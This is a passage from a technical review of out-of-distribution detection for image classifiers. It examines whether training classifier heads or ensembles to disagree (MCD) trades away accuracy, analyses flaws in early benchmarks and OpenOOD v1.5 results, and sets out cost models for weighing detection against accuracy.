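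The developer sets the limit on the classification loss near that of an ordinary classifier. After any epoch that exceeds a limit by more than a small tolerance, training multiplies the penalty for exceeding it by a constant. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove for two classes that the solution stays within both limits, up to an error that shrinks as the sample grows. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network. In Shah's test, WOODS still lost some accuracy.

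### Rewarding disagreement in ordinary ensembles

Shared weights can't be the only reason that heads lose accuracy, because separate networks also lose accuracy when training rewards them for disagreeing. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles to test when such a reward helps. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, with four networks per ensemble (three for ImageNet). ResNet-8 and LeNet served as small networks, and the large ones included ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-10 and DenseNet.

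Each ensemble trained with one of four measures of disagreement added to its loss. One of these was the single-input mutual information, and another was the variance of the probabilities that the members give to the right class. A weight determined whether the loss rewarded disagreement or penalised it, and how strongly. Abe and colleagues counted a change in accuracy as real if it was larger than two standard errors of the ordinary ensembles' accuracy:

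| Networks | Training | Accuracy fell | No clear change | Accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Disagreement rewarded | 14% | 8% | 78% |
| Large | Disagreement rewarded | 61% | 29% | 10% |
| Small | Disagreement penalised | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Large | Disagreement penalised | 26% | 50% | 24% |

(The paper's main text gives slightly different figures, such as 73% instead of 78% for the share of small networks that gained accuracy.) The effect also depends on which measure of disagreement is rewarded. Rewarding variance raised accuracy in all 20 small ensembles that used it, while another measure raised it in 10 of 23 and lowered it in 11. For large networks, rewarding mutual information did the least harm of the four measures, but it still lowered accuracy in half of the ensembles.

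On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks was 71.49% accurate. Accuracy was 71.10% with a moderate reward for disagreement and 70.16% with a strong one. With a slight penalty for disagreement, it was 71.37%. Abe and colleagues ran too few ImageNet ensembles to estimate the variation between runs, so only the drop with the strong reward is reasonably clear.

Their explanation starts from an exact decomposition. If member $m$ gives the right class a probability of $p^{(m)}_y$, then

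$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p^{(m)}_y\Big) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(-\log p^{(m)}_y\big) - J.$$

The left side is the ensemble's loss, and the first term on the right is the average loss of its members. The last term, $J$, is called the Jensen gap. It is zero when all members give the right class the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities spread out. More disagreement therefore lowers the ensemble's loss only if $J$ grows by more than the average loss does.

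This can't happen for a picture that every member already classifies correctly and with confidence. Suppose four members all give a bowl of ramen a probability of 99% for ramen. The ensemble's loss is 0.010. If one member drops to 50%, $J$ rises from 0 to 0.039, but the members' average loss rises from 0.010 to 0.181, so the ensemble's loss rises to 0.142. The other members can't compensate because their probabilities are already close to 100%. The averaged prediction is still ramen, at 87%, so this one change doesn't lower accuracy. It takes a larger change, or changes in several members, to make the ensemble wrong.

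A wrong prediction leaves more room for improvement. If the correct label is ramen and all four members give ramen 40% and pho 60%, the ensemble is wrong, but if one member moves to 90% for ramen, the average becomes 52.5% and the ensemble is right. Small networks make many such uncertain or wrong predictions, while large networks are mostly confident and correct. In an ordinary ensemble of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, about 55% of the predictions had confidence above 90%, and about 95% of those were right.

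Ideally, training would make the members disagree only where the ensemble would otherwise be wrong. Abe and colleagues point out that such a method would be a perfect error detector. When they looked at the test pictures on which training had produced the most disagreement, they found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly.

They also tested the explanation by changing how confident the networks could be. When they trained large networks with a squared-error loss, which doesn't confine outputs to probabilities between 0 and 1, rewarding disagreement improved 12 of 16 ensembles. Label smoothing, which trains a classifier to give the right class a probability slightly below 100%, reduced the harm, but accuracy still fell as the reward for disagreement increased, so this evidence is less conclusive.

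### Does this apply away from the training data?

Abe and colleagues reward disagreement on labelled training pictures, which have right answers. No dish label is correct for a street photograph, so disagreement there can't make a correct prediction worse. Their review of earlier work also separates methods that seek disagreement on the training set from methods that seek it on additional data. The second group includes ERD, Agree to Disagree, and Diversify and Disambiguate, and Abe and colleagues list all three as improving on ordinary ensembles in some respect.

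Their results therefore apply most directly to SED, which also rewards disagreement on labelled pictures and whose most extreme version had an accuracy of 1.0%. They also apply to the familiar pictures in MCD's unlabelled mixture, most of which a pre-trained network already classifies correctly and with confidence. ERD trains on the same kind of mixture but uses early stopping to limit disagreement on familiar pictures. If all the unlabelled pictures are unfamiliar, accuracy can fall only through weights that are used for both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. All the unlabelled pictures were unfamiliar in Agree to Disagree's CIFAR-10 test, where accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

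Abe and colleagues tested their ensembles on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, and accuracy followed the same pattern as on ordinary test pictures. This is evidence about covariate shift, but they didn't measure how well the ensembles detect new classes. A reward that lowers accuracy could still improve detection, as it did for SED.

Later work has not settled how much disagreement is best. Fredsgaard and Schmidt write that the benefit of rewarding disagreement in large models is debated. They also point to "learner collusion", Jeffares and colleagues' term for ensemble members increasing their measured diversity without improving their predictions on new data.

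Şuteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, argue for an intermediate amount of diversity. They note that Abe and colleagues studied only differences in the members' outputs, and they encourage differences in the members' weights instead. All members share one backbone, but each has its own set of factors between 0 and 1 that scale the backbone's features. An additional loss encourages members to rely on different features, so two members can give the same answer for different reasons. A single setting controls how far they specialise. When Şuteu and Şerban varied this setting for a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, an intermediate value gave the best results.

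Trained from scratch on that task, their four-member ensemble had an accuracy of 84.4%, compared with 80.3% for a single network and 82.5% for four separate networks. Its AUROC for OOD detection was 82.6%, compared with 64.2% and 67.9%. They also tried something closer to MCD's procedure and converted a finished classifier into an ensemble by brief fine-tuning:

| Training data | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
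|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 95.1% | 94.3% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 95.4% | 95.1% | 93.2% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 78.3% | 77.5% | 77.9% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 80.3% | 80.2% | 64.2% | 75.7% |

Accuracy fell by at most 0.8 points, far less than in the tests of MCD, but detection improved clearly in only one of the four cases and got worse in two. Şuteu and Şerban attribute their method's weaker detection to the shared backbone, whose features limit what the members can disagree about.

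## Do the gains hold up on a common benchmark?

In Yu and Aizawa's tests, MCD's AUROC never fell below 99.6%. On a common benchmark, with different networks and test images, it ranged from 75% to 91%. Some of this difference arose because the earlier tests were unusually easy in several ways.

### Why the first scores were so high

Yu and Aizawa fine-tuned each network on the same images they tested it on. They used other images from the same datasets, labelled as ID or OOD, to tune settings and decide when to stop training. Each network could therefore adapt to one particular OOD dataset, and they could check how well it was adapting.

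The OOD pictures were also flawed. Liang, Li and Srikant prepared them for ODIN by cropping or shrinking large photographs (*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, 2017). A random crop often shows only part of an object or a bit of wall, whereas CIFAR pictures usually show whole objects. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) points out that the shrunken TinyImageNet and LSUN pictures contain unintended artefacts, and that Tack and colleagues released corrected versions in 2020.

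The simplest way to shrink a picture from 256 to 32 pixels a side produces such artefacts. It keeps one pixel from each block of 64, which makes smooth edges jagged. Better methods average neighbouring pixels. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) compares several methods of shrinking the LSUN pictures for detectors trained on CIFAR. The simplest method produced the pictures most like those in the released set, and existing detectors had unusually low FPR95 values on them.

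A network can learn a lot from traces like these. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) trained networks to tell which of several large web collections a photograph came from. It also trained three networks on only the resizing errors, obtained by shrinking each photograph, enlarging it again and subtracting the original. These were right 88% to 89% of the time, compared with 84% to 87% for the same networks trained on the photographs.

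Yu and Aizawa tested every detector in their comparison on the same flawed images, but only MCD was also trained on them. MCD's heads could therefore learn to disagree on images with jagged edges, whereas ODIN could benefit from those edges only if they happened to lower an ordinary classifier's confidence.

### Familiar objects from another collection

*Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests whether detectors recognise new classes or merely new sources. TinyImageNet contains golden retrievers and chihuahuas, which the usual test counts as OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier even though CIFAR-10 has a class for dogs. The paper's revised test counts such pictures as ID. These are the results for the DenseNet models that the designers of each method had released:

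| Detector | AUROC, usual test | AUROC, revised test | FPR95, usual test | FPR95, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 99.8% | 88.8% | 0.46% | 55.0% |
| Energy | 99.5% | 90.4% | 1.56% | 50.6% |
| MCD | 99.9% | 88.9% | 0.01% | 68.6% |

Some of this decline comes from relabeling alone. The revised test counts 1,207 of the 10,000 TinyImageNet pictures as ID. Suppose a detector ranks every TinyImageNet picture as more unusual than every CIFAR-10 picture, and orders the TinyImageNet pictures at random. The relabeling would lower its AUROC from 100% to 94.6% and raise its FPR95 from 0% to 54%.

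A detector that still separated the two collections perfectly would have an AUROC of 89.2% even if it ranked all 1,207 familiar pictures as more unusual than all the unfamiliar ones. MCD and ODIN both scored slightly less, so they must also have become worse at telling the collections apart. The most likely explanation is that the revised test uses TinyImageNet pictures prepared differently, without the cues that had made them easy to spot.

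Yu and Aizawa had partly anticipated the worry about overfitting by fine-tuning on one OOD collection and evaluating on another. The detection errors were still low, at 0.5% and 0.7%, but the heads differed somewhat less on a collection they hadn't seen. On cropped TinyImageNet pictures, the average entropy difference was 2.39 after fine-tuning on LSUN and 3.08 after fine-tuning on TinyImageNet itself.

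That test used only cropped pictures, so it doesn't show whether MCD would transfer from patches to whole objects, or from photographs to handwritten digits. The later paper has a harder test, in which ResNet-18 networks trained with TinyImageNet as the unlabelled data were tested on six collections, including textures, house numbers and scenes. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, MCD's average AUROC was 83.9%, about the same as the 83.8% of the energy score, which needs no unlabelled pictures. MCD's FPR95 was much worse, at 73.0% against 50.0% for the energy score. With CIFAR-100, MCD did worse on both measures. The paper concludes that MCD overfits the OOD pictures it trains on.

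### How OpenOOD v1.5 tests a detector

Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 because results like these were hard to compare. They checked the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of OOD data. Even the first version of OpenOOD used training outliers that shared classes with the OOD test images.

Version 1.5 separates the data more carefully. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD pictures come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, excluding 1,203 TinyImageNet pictures that overlap with CIFAR. The far-OOD pictures are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Methods that need outliers train on TIN-597, which shares no classes with the OOD test pictures. Tuning uses 1,000 TinyImageNet pictures from 20 other classes that are also absent from the test.

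The CIFAR-100 test is the same except that CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 among the near-OOD pictures. A larger test, ImageNet-200, uses 200 ImageNet classes as ID data and the other 800 as outliers. ImageNet covers so many subjects that Zhang and colleagues could not sort its OOD collections by meaning. They sorted them by how well existing detectors did, so "near-OOD" there means "hard to detect". The plain classifiers for these three tests, available on OpenOOD's code page, are ResNet-18 networks from three separate training runs.

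To fit these rules, MCD had to use a set of known outliers instead of an unlabelled mixture that includes the test pictures. The appendix describes the method only as an ensemble of heads that learn to disagree on OOD samples, and doesn't specify how the benchmark turns the heads' outputs into a score. For ensembles trained to disagree, the choice of score can change the AUROC by tens of points. The benchmark therefore tests training heads to disagree on outliers, but may not test Yu and Aizawa's rule of comparing the L1 distance with a threshold.

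### The results

Two other methods in the benchmark also train on outliers. UDG is the grouping method from *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which looks for familiar pictures among the outliers and gives them class labels. MixOE blends ID pictures with outliers and trains the classifier to become gradually less confident as the share of the outlier grows. The AUROC and accuracy values, averaged over three runs, were:

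| Training data | Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax baseline | 88.03% | 90.73% | 95.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | MCD | 91.03% | 91.00% | 94.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | OE | 94.82% | 96.00% | 94.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | UDG | 89.91% | 94.06% | 92.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixOE | 88.73% | 91.93% | 94.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax baseline | 80.27% | 77.76% | 77.25% |
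| CIFAR-100 | MCD | 77.07% | 74.72% | 75.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | OE | 88.30% | 81.41% | 76.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | UDG | 78.02% | 79.59% | 71.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixOE | 80.95% | 76.40% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet-200 | Softmax baseline | 83.34% | 90.13% | 86.37% |
| ImageNet-200 | MCD | 83.62% | 88.94% | 86.12% |
| ImageNet-200 | OE | 84.84% | 89.02% | 85.82% |
| ImageNet-200 | UDG | 74.30% | 82.09% | 68.11% |
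| ImageNet-200 | MixOE | 82.62% | 88.27% | 85.71% |

MCD's only clear success was near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10, where it raised AUROC by 3 points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than the plain classifier on near-OOD detection, far-OOD detection and accuracy. On ImageNet-200, it gained 0.3 points of AUROC on near-OOD pictures and lost 1.2 on far-OOD pictures. Averaged over the six AUROC values, MCD was 0.6 points below the softmax baseline, which needs neither outliers nor a second head.

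On the benchmark, MCD lost only 0.1 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100. With the same type of network, *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* found losses of 4.5 and 7.9 points. The unlabelled pictures in that study included familiar classes, especially for CIFAR-100, whose classes appear in 25% of TinyImageNet's test pictures. The benchmark's outliers are supposed to include none. This fits the explanation that familiar pictures among the unlabelled ones cause much of MCD's loss, although the two studies may also have trained their networks differently.

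The benchmark also comes closest to a direct comparison of one head (OE) with two (MCD), since both methods train on the same outliers. OE detected near-OOD pictures better in all three tests, by 3.8, 11.2 and 1.2 points. It also detected far-OOD pictures better, though only by 0.1 points on ImageNet-200. These detection scores show no benefit from the second head. MCD was about 0.3 points more accurate than OE on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, but 1.0 points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

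UDG's accuracy on ImageNet-200 is 68.11%, 18 points below the plain classifier's. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the benchmark's design may. UDG's designers made it for outlier sets that include some pictures from the classes the classifier was trained on. The ImageNet-200 outliers all come from other classes, so every label UDG gives them is wrong. In the designers' own test, which did include such pictures, UDG beat OE by 4.9 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10.

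MCD may be at a similar disadvantage, because the benchmark deliberately rules out the unlabelled test batch that MCD's designers meant it to use. The results measure how MCD handles new kinds of OOD input, not how well it sorts a batch already collected. But Țifrea and colleagues found that even with such a batch, MCD did worse than an ordinary ensemble on new classes that closely resemble the known ones.

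### When the outliers resemble the test pictures

OE's largest gain was 8 points, on near-OOD images with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. Zhang and colleagues attribute its lead there to the similarity between its training outliers and TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD datasets.

This helps with new photographs that resemble the outliers, because training has already lowered the classifier's confidence on similar inputs. A handwritten digit resembles neither the outliers nor the ID pictures, so training barely constrains the classifier's output on it, and the classifier may still be confident.

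Keeping the classes separate doesn't remove this advantage, because two sets of pictures can show different objects and still share a source and a style. If the near-OOD score is the plain average of the two collections and OE had learned to recognise TinyImageNet's style perfectly, it would need an AUROC of only 76.6% on CIFAR-10 to reach the reported 88.3%, which is below the baseline's average of 80.3%. Much of the gain could therefore come from recognising a source, the same problem that affected the early tests.

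The outliers' resemblance to the test inputs can't fully explain OE's gains. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, OE also raised the far-OOD AUROC by 5.3 points, although the digits and textures in that test look nothing like the outliers. MCD trained on the same outliers but showed no comparable gain, so the loss function matters as well as the data.

The accuracies Wan and colleagues report for plain and OE-trained CIFAR classifiers match the benchmark's to the second decimal. They are probably the same measurements. If so, they don't independently confirm that OE lowers accuracy only slightly.

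### Post-hoc detectors on larger datasets

Three post-hoc detectors, none of which can lower accuracy, show how the rankings change with the dataset. KNN measures how far a picture's features are from those of the nearest training pictures, ReAct caps unusually large features, and ASH removes most of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest. Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC followed by the far-OOD AUROC:

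| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 88.03% / 90.73% | 83.34% / 90.13% | 76.02% / 85.23% |
| KNN | 90.64% / 92.96% | 81.57% / 93.16% | 71.10% / 90.18% |
| ReAct | 87.11% / 90.42% | 81.87% / 92.31% | 77.38% / 93.67% |
| ASH | 75.27% / 78.49% | 82.38% / 93.90% | 78.17% / 95.74% |
| MCD | 91.03% / 91.00% | 83.62% / 88.94% | – |
| OE | 94.82% / 96.00% | 84.84% / 89.02% | – |

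ASH is far behind the baseline on CIFAR-10 but has the best result in the table on ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet-200, all three post-hoc detectors beat both MCD and OE by 3 to 5 points on far-OOD images, but trail both on near-OOD images. The benchmark has no outlier set for ImageNet-1K, so it has no results for MCD or OE there.

Zhang and colleagues aren't sure why training methods lose their advantage on larger datasets. They suggest that these methods may need larger models or longer training.

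Ordinary improvements to training also compete well with methods designed for OOD detection. RegMixup, which wasn't designed for that purpose, trains a classifier on blends of labelled pictures as well as the originals. On ImageNet-200, a RegMixup classifier with the softmax baseline as its score had a near-OOD AUROC of 84.13%, a far-OOD AUROC of 90.81% and an accuracy of 87.25%. It beat MCD on all three measures without training on any outliers, and it was also more accurate than the plain classifier.

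AugMix, which blends each image with altered copies of itself, had a similar effect on ImageNet-1K. It raised accuracy from 76.18% to 77.63% and, with ASH as the score, near-OOD AUROC from 78.17% to 82.16%. A developer who compares only against a plain classifier could easily overlook options like these, which improve both detection and accuracy.

All these scores come from tests in which the ID pictures look like the training data. Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test that adds corrupted pictures, drawings and newly collected photographs of the ImageNet classes to the ID side. This lowered most detectors' near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K by more than 10 points. The softmax baseline's score fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, because the classifier is also less confident about familiar objects whose appearance has changed.

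### How much do the scores vary between runs?

Networks that differ only in their random seed can have quite different detection scores. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, MCD's far-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over three runs, four times its average lead of 0.27 points over the baseline. Two runs of MCD would typically differ by about 1.6 points, and occasionally by 3. Its near-OOD gain of 3 points is more convincing, since its standard deviation was only 0.12.

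Far-OOD scores often vary more than near-OOD scores. On CIFAR-100, OE's standard deviation was 0.10 points for near-OOD and 1.49 for far-OOD, and UDG's was 0.10 and 1.77. The energy score shows the same pattern, at 0.08 and 0.61, so training on outliers can't be the only cause. A plausible reason is that training constrains a network least on inputs far from its training data, so its outputs there depend more on its random starting weights.

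Accuracy varies less, with a standard deviation of at most 0.17 points for MCD and 0.42 for OE. MCD's loss of 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 is therefore well beyond chance, but its loss of 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the plain classifier's variation of 0.3 points.

With only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution. Some methods vary so much between runs that their average score means little. For example, OpenGAN, which trains a separate network to recognise unusual features, averaged a far-OOD AUROC of 54.6% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points.

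### Beyond everyday photographs

*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) applies many of the same post-hoc detectors as OpenOOD v1.5 (Zhang et al., 2024) to medical images, and the rankings change again. One detector, MDSEns, measures how unusual an image's features are in several layers of the network. Its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 60%, one of the lowest in OpenOOD v1.5, but it reached 92% in one of the medical tests, where KNN reached 62%.

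MDSEns also distinguished the ordinary ID pictures from medical pictures with only a covariate shift, with an AUROC of 99%. It may be responding mainly to how the pictures were made, which would help it spot a new scanner but also cause false alarms on familiar tissue. A good result for MCD or OE on photographs is therefore weak evidence of how well either would work in a hospital.

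## When is better detection worth a loss of accuracy?

Whether to give up some correct labels for better detection depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a developer can't decide from AUROC and ID accuracy alone.

### The cost per input

A system that can classify or reject an input can make three kinds of mistake. It can accept an OOD input (a miss), reject an ID input (a false alarm), or accept an ID input and give it the wrong class. The usual detection task includes only the first two, and *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) defines it as minimising a weighted sum of the two. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) includes all three and gives each its own weight.

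Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are OOD, $m$ the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses, $r$ the share of ID inputs that it rejects, and $e$ the error rate on the ID inputs that it accepts. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost per input is

$$C = \pi\, m\, c_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\big[\, r\, c_{\text{rej}} + (1-r)\, e\, c_{\text{err}} \,\big],$$

where $c_{\text{miss}}$, $c_{\text{rej}}$ and $c_{\text{err}}$ are the costs of a missed OOD input, a rejected ID input and a misclassification. When $r$ is 5%, $m$ is the FPR95.

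Now compare two systems that reject the same share of ID inputs. The second misses fewer OOD inputs, by $\Delta m$, but its error rate is higher by $\Delta e$. The cost of rejections cancels, and the second system is cheaper when

$$\pi\, \Delta m\, c_{\text{miss}} > (1-\pi)(1-r)\, \Delta e\, c_{\text{err}}.$$

If $\Delta m$ is positive, this means that the share of OOD inputs must exceed

$$\pi^* = \frac{(1-r)\,\Delta e\, c_{\text{err}}}{(1-r)\,\Delta e\, c_{\text{err}} + \Delta m\, c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

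### An illustration

This example combines figures from different experiments, so it is only an illustration. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Yu and Aizawa's MCD missed 1.9% of resized TinyImageNet images, while the leave-out ensemble missed 20.6%. Suppose both systems reject 5% of ID inputs and choosing MCD lowers accuracy on accepted inputs by 5 percentage points, the size of the drop Yu and Aizawa report after fine-tuning.

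If missing an OOD input is as harmful as misclassifying an ID input, MCD's better detection is worth its loss of accuracy only when more than about 20% of inputs are OOD. If a miss is ten times as harmful, about 2.5% is enough. Out of 1,000 inputs of which 10 are OOD, MCD would catch about two more OOD inputs and misclassify about 47 more ID inputs, so a miss would have to be about 25 times as harmful as a misclassification to justify using MCD.

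The break-even share rises quickly as the detection gain shrinks. With the same 5-point loss of accuracy, it is:

| Fall in missed OOD inputs | Equal costs | A miss costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 41.2 points | 10.3% | 1.1% |
| 18.7 points | 20.3% | 2.5% |
| 10 points | 32.2% | 4.5% |
| 5 points | 48.7% | 8.7% |
| 1 point | 82.6% | 32.2% |

The first row compares MCD with ODIN, which missed 43.1% of the same pictures. ODIN is arguably the fairer comparison because it uses an ordinary classifier, which is also the baseline for the 5% drop. But in the later test on six OOD collections, MCD missed more OOD inputs than the energy score did. If MCD's classifier also makes more errors, using MCD isn't worthwhile, whatever share of the inputs is OOD.

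A smaller loss of accuracy lowers the break-even share just as much. If accuracy falls by 0.5 points instead of 5, the 18.7-point gain is worthwhile once 2.5% of inputs are out-of-distribution, even if both kinds of error are equally serious. Anumasa and colleagues attached five heads to a frozen Spikformer backbone, which improved FPR95 by 20.3 points and lowered accuracy by 0.02 points. The break-even share in that case is about 0.1%.

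Some classes can lose much more accuracy than the average. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) trains an object detector to recognise an additional class for unknown objects by replacing some of the labelled objects in the training pictures with synthetic outliers. Average precision, a score for finding and labelling objects, fell from 40.8 to 38.8 across all classes. It fell by 1.2 points for cars (from 58.3), 3.5 for bicycles (from 35.8) and 3.2 for trailers (from 16.6). If overlooking a bicycle is worse than overlooking a car, a single value of $c_{\text{err}}$ understates the harm. Part of this loss may be avoidable, since buses are also rare but were never replaced by synthetic outliers, and they lost only 0.7 points.

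The convention of rejecting 5% of ID inputs also has a cost. If 1% of inputs are OOD, the leave-out ensemble catches about 8 OOD inputs per 1,000 and rejects about 50 familiar ones. Unless a miss costs at least six times as much as a rejection, the developer should raise the threshold or do without the detector. (This ignores the benefit of rejecting ID inputs that the classifier would have got wrong.)

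### The best classifier does not depend on the costs

In principle, no one has to give up accuracy for detection. Let $g(x)$ be the density of OOD inputs at $x$ divided by the density of ID inputs there, and let $\rho(x)$ be the probability that the classifier's label is wrong if $x$ is an ID input. Setting $c_{\text{err}} = 1$ and comparing the expected cost of accepting $x$ with that of rejecting it gives the rule to reject when

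$$\rho(x) + c_{\text{miss}}\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\, g(x) > c_{\text{rej}}.$$

The predicted label matters only when the system accepts an ID input, so the classifier with the fewest ID errors is optimal whatever the three costs and the share of OOD inputs, as Franc and colleagues prove. The costs and the OOD share affect only the decision to reject. The trade-off arises in practice because one network has to use the same weights to classify ID inputs and detect OOD ones.

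For example, suppose a rejection is a fifth as bad as a misclassification, a miss is ten times as bad as one, and 1% of inputs are OOD. The factor in front of $g(x)$ is then 0.101. A clear photograph of ramen, with a 1% chance of error and a density ratio of 1, scores 0.11, below the threshold of 0.2. A bowl that could be ramen or pho, with a 40% chance of error and a ratio of 0.1, scores 0.41, so the system rejects it even though it is familiar. A street photograph with a ratio of 50 scores about 5, however confident the classifier is.

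The density ratio alone is the best possible score for telling OOD inputs from ID inputs, but not for reducing errors on the ID inputs a system accepts. Franc and colleagues showed this with artificial one-dimensional data, for which they could calculate the density ratio and the probability of a wrong label exactly. They required each system to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. The density ratio alone had an AUROC of 88% and an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted ID inputs. Adding the probability of a wrong label, with a suitable weight, lowered the error rate to 13.3%. The probability of a wrong label alone couldn't meet both requirements. All these systems used the same classifier, so their accuracy over all ID inputs was identical.

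In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derive a similar rule from a limit on the share of inputs the system may reject. Such a limit suits a hospital whose staff can review only so many pictures a day. They also show why the highest softmax probability can't replace the density ratio. If a picture fits all ten known dishes equally well, its highest softmax probability is 10% whether the chance that it shows an unlisted dish is 0% or 90%, so no threshold on that probability can separate the two cases.

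### One network to classify and another to detect

Yu and Aizawa propose using the original network to classify and the fine-tuned one only to detect, so that its 5% drop in accuracy no longer affects the labels. They count two network passes per picture for MCD at test time, compared with one for the softmax baseline, three for ODIN and 15 for the leave-out ensemble. Two complete networks also take about twice the memory of one, but they can run in parallel, so with enough hardware the user need not wait longer.

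The extra computation often costs less than the mistakes it prevents. In the illustration with 1% OOD inputs, the 18.7-point gain prevents 0.00187 misses per picture. If a miss costs one dollar, the second network is worth running if it costs less than about 0.19 cents per picture. On a phone or a satellite, memory and power may matter more than money. Light heads on a frozen backbone avoid most of the overhead, but they can use only the features the backbone already provides.

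Adding a second network doesn't make MCD better at recognising kinds of OOD input absent from its unlabelled data. It also doesn't help with ID inputs that the original network misclassifies, because the two-head network's heads were trained to disagree on unfamiliar pictures rather than to predict the original network's errors. The two-head network may reject a blurred curry that the original network would have labelled correctly. The developer also has to update both networks whenever they add a dish or retrain on new photographs.

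Using a separate network for detection also weakens the case for classifier heads, because that network could be a binary classifier like the one Țifrea and colleagues compared with ERD.

### Detectors that leave the classifier unchanged

Post-hoc detectors achieve the same separation without a second network. One that misses fewer OOD inputs at the same rejection rate is not necessarily preferable at every value of $\pi$, because the formula includes the error rate on *accepted* inputs, which depends on which ID inputs the detector rejects.

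*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measures how well detectors distinguish correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones. Averaged over 56 ImageNet classifiers, the AUROC was 84.75% for the highest softmax probability and 63.15% for KNN. GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers, scored 50.03%, which is chance level, so its rejections are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes.

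Which in-distribution (ID) inputs a detector rejects can matter as much as a few points of ID accuracy. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 76.2% and the detector rejects 5% of ID inputs. If the rejections are unrelated to the errors, 23.8% of the accepted ID inputs are misclassified. If the classifier got every rejected input wrong, the figure is 19.8%. Real detectors fall between these extremes.

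Because GRAM's score is largely insensitive to classification errors, a system could use it to find OOD inputs and use the highest softmax probability to find likely errors. GRAM's AUROC for distinguishing ID from OOD pictures was about 90% whether or not the ID pictures were classified correctly. The highest softmax probability had an AUROC of 90.72% for correctly classified ID pictures, but only 67.70% for misclassified ones.

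A second score can also be learned from the kind of data that MCD uses. The POSCOD method in *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) leaves an ordinary trained classifier unchanged and fits a small model on its features to tell the labelled ID pictures from an unlabelled mixture. It then converts the result into an estimate of the density ratio $g(x)$. The final score adds a weighted version of this estimate to the probability of a wrong label.

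The small model needs a correction because the mixture also contains ID pictures. Suppose the two sets are equally large and half the mixture is ID. Two thirds of all the ID pictures are then in the labelled set, so even a perfectly familiar picture should get a probability of only 67% of coming from there. POSCOD gives its estimate an upper limit and learns that limit from the data:

$$P(\text{labelled} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + a + e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x)}}.$$

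Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of features, with a constant added, and the model learns $\theta$ and $a$. In the example, the right value of $a$ is 0.5. The fitted value of $a$ is also an estimate of the share of OOD pictures in the mixture, which MCD's fixed margin doesn't take into account.

On ImageNet, Franc, Paplham and Prusa averaged the error rate on accepted ID pictures and the share of OOD pictures accepted, then averaged the result over all acceptance rates. Lower values are better:

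| Score | Hard near-OOD classes (SSB-hard) | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 17.5% | 9.4% |
| POSCOD's density ratio alone | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| Both combined | 6.4% | 4.2% |

These results suggest that unlabelled data can greatly improve detection without reducing ID accuracy. But the unlabelled OOD pictures came from the same collections as the test pictures and made up half the mixture, so the small model may have learned to recognise which collection a picture came from, as MCD may have in its early tests. The small model was also compared with post-hoc scores that didn't use such a mixture, not with MCD.

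*SCOD* also proves that if a method learns only from ID data and assumes nothing about the distributions, no amount of data can guarantee a nearly optimal system for every possible kind of OOD input. This doesn't rule out good results on particular kinds, but those results depend on assumptions about which OOD inputs will arrive.

### Do accuracy and detection rise together?

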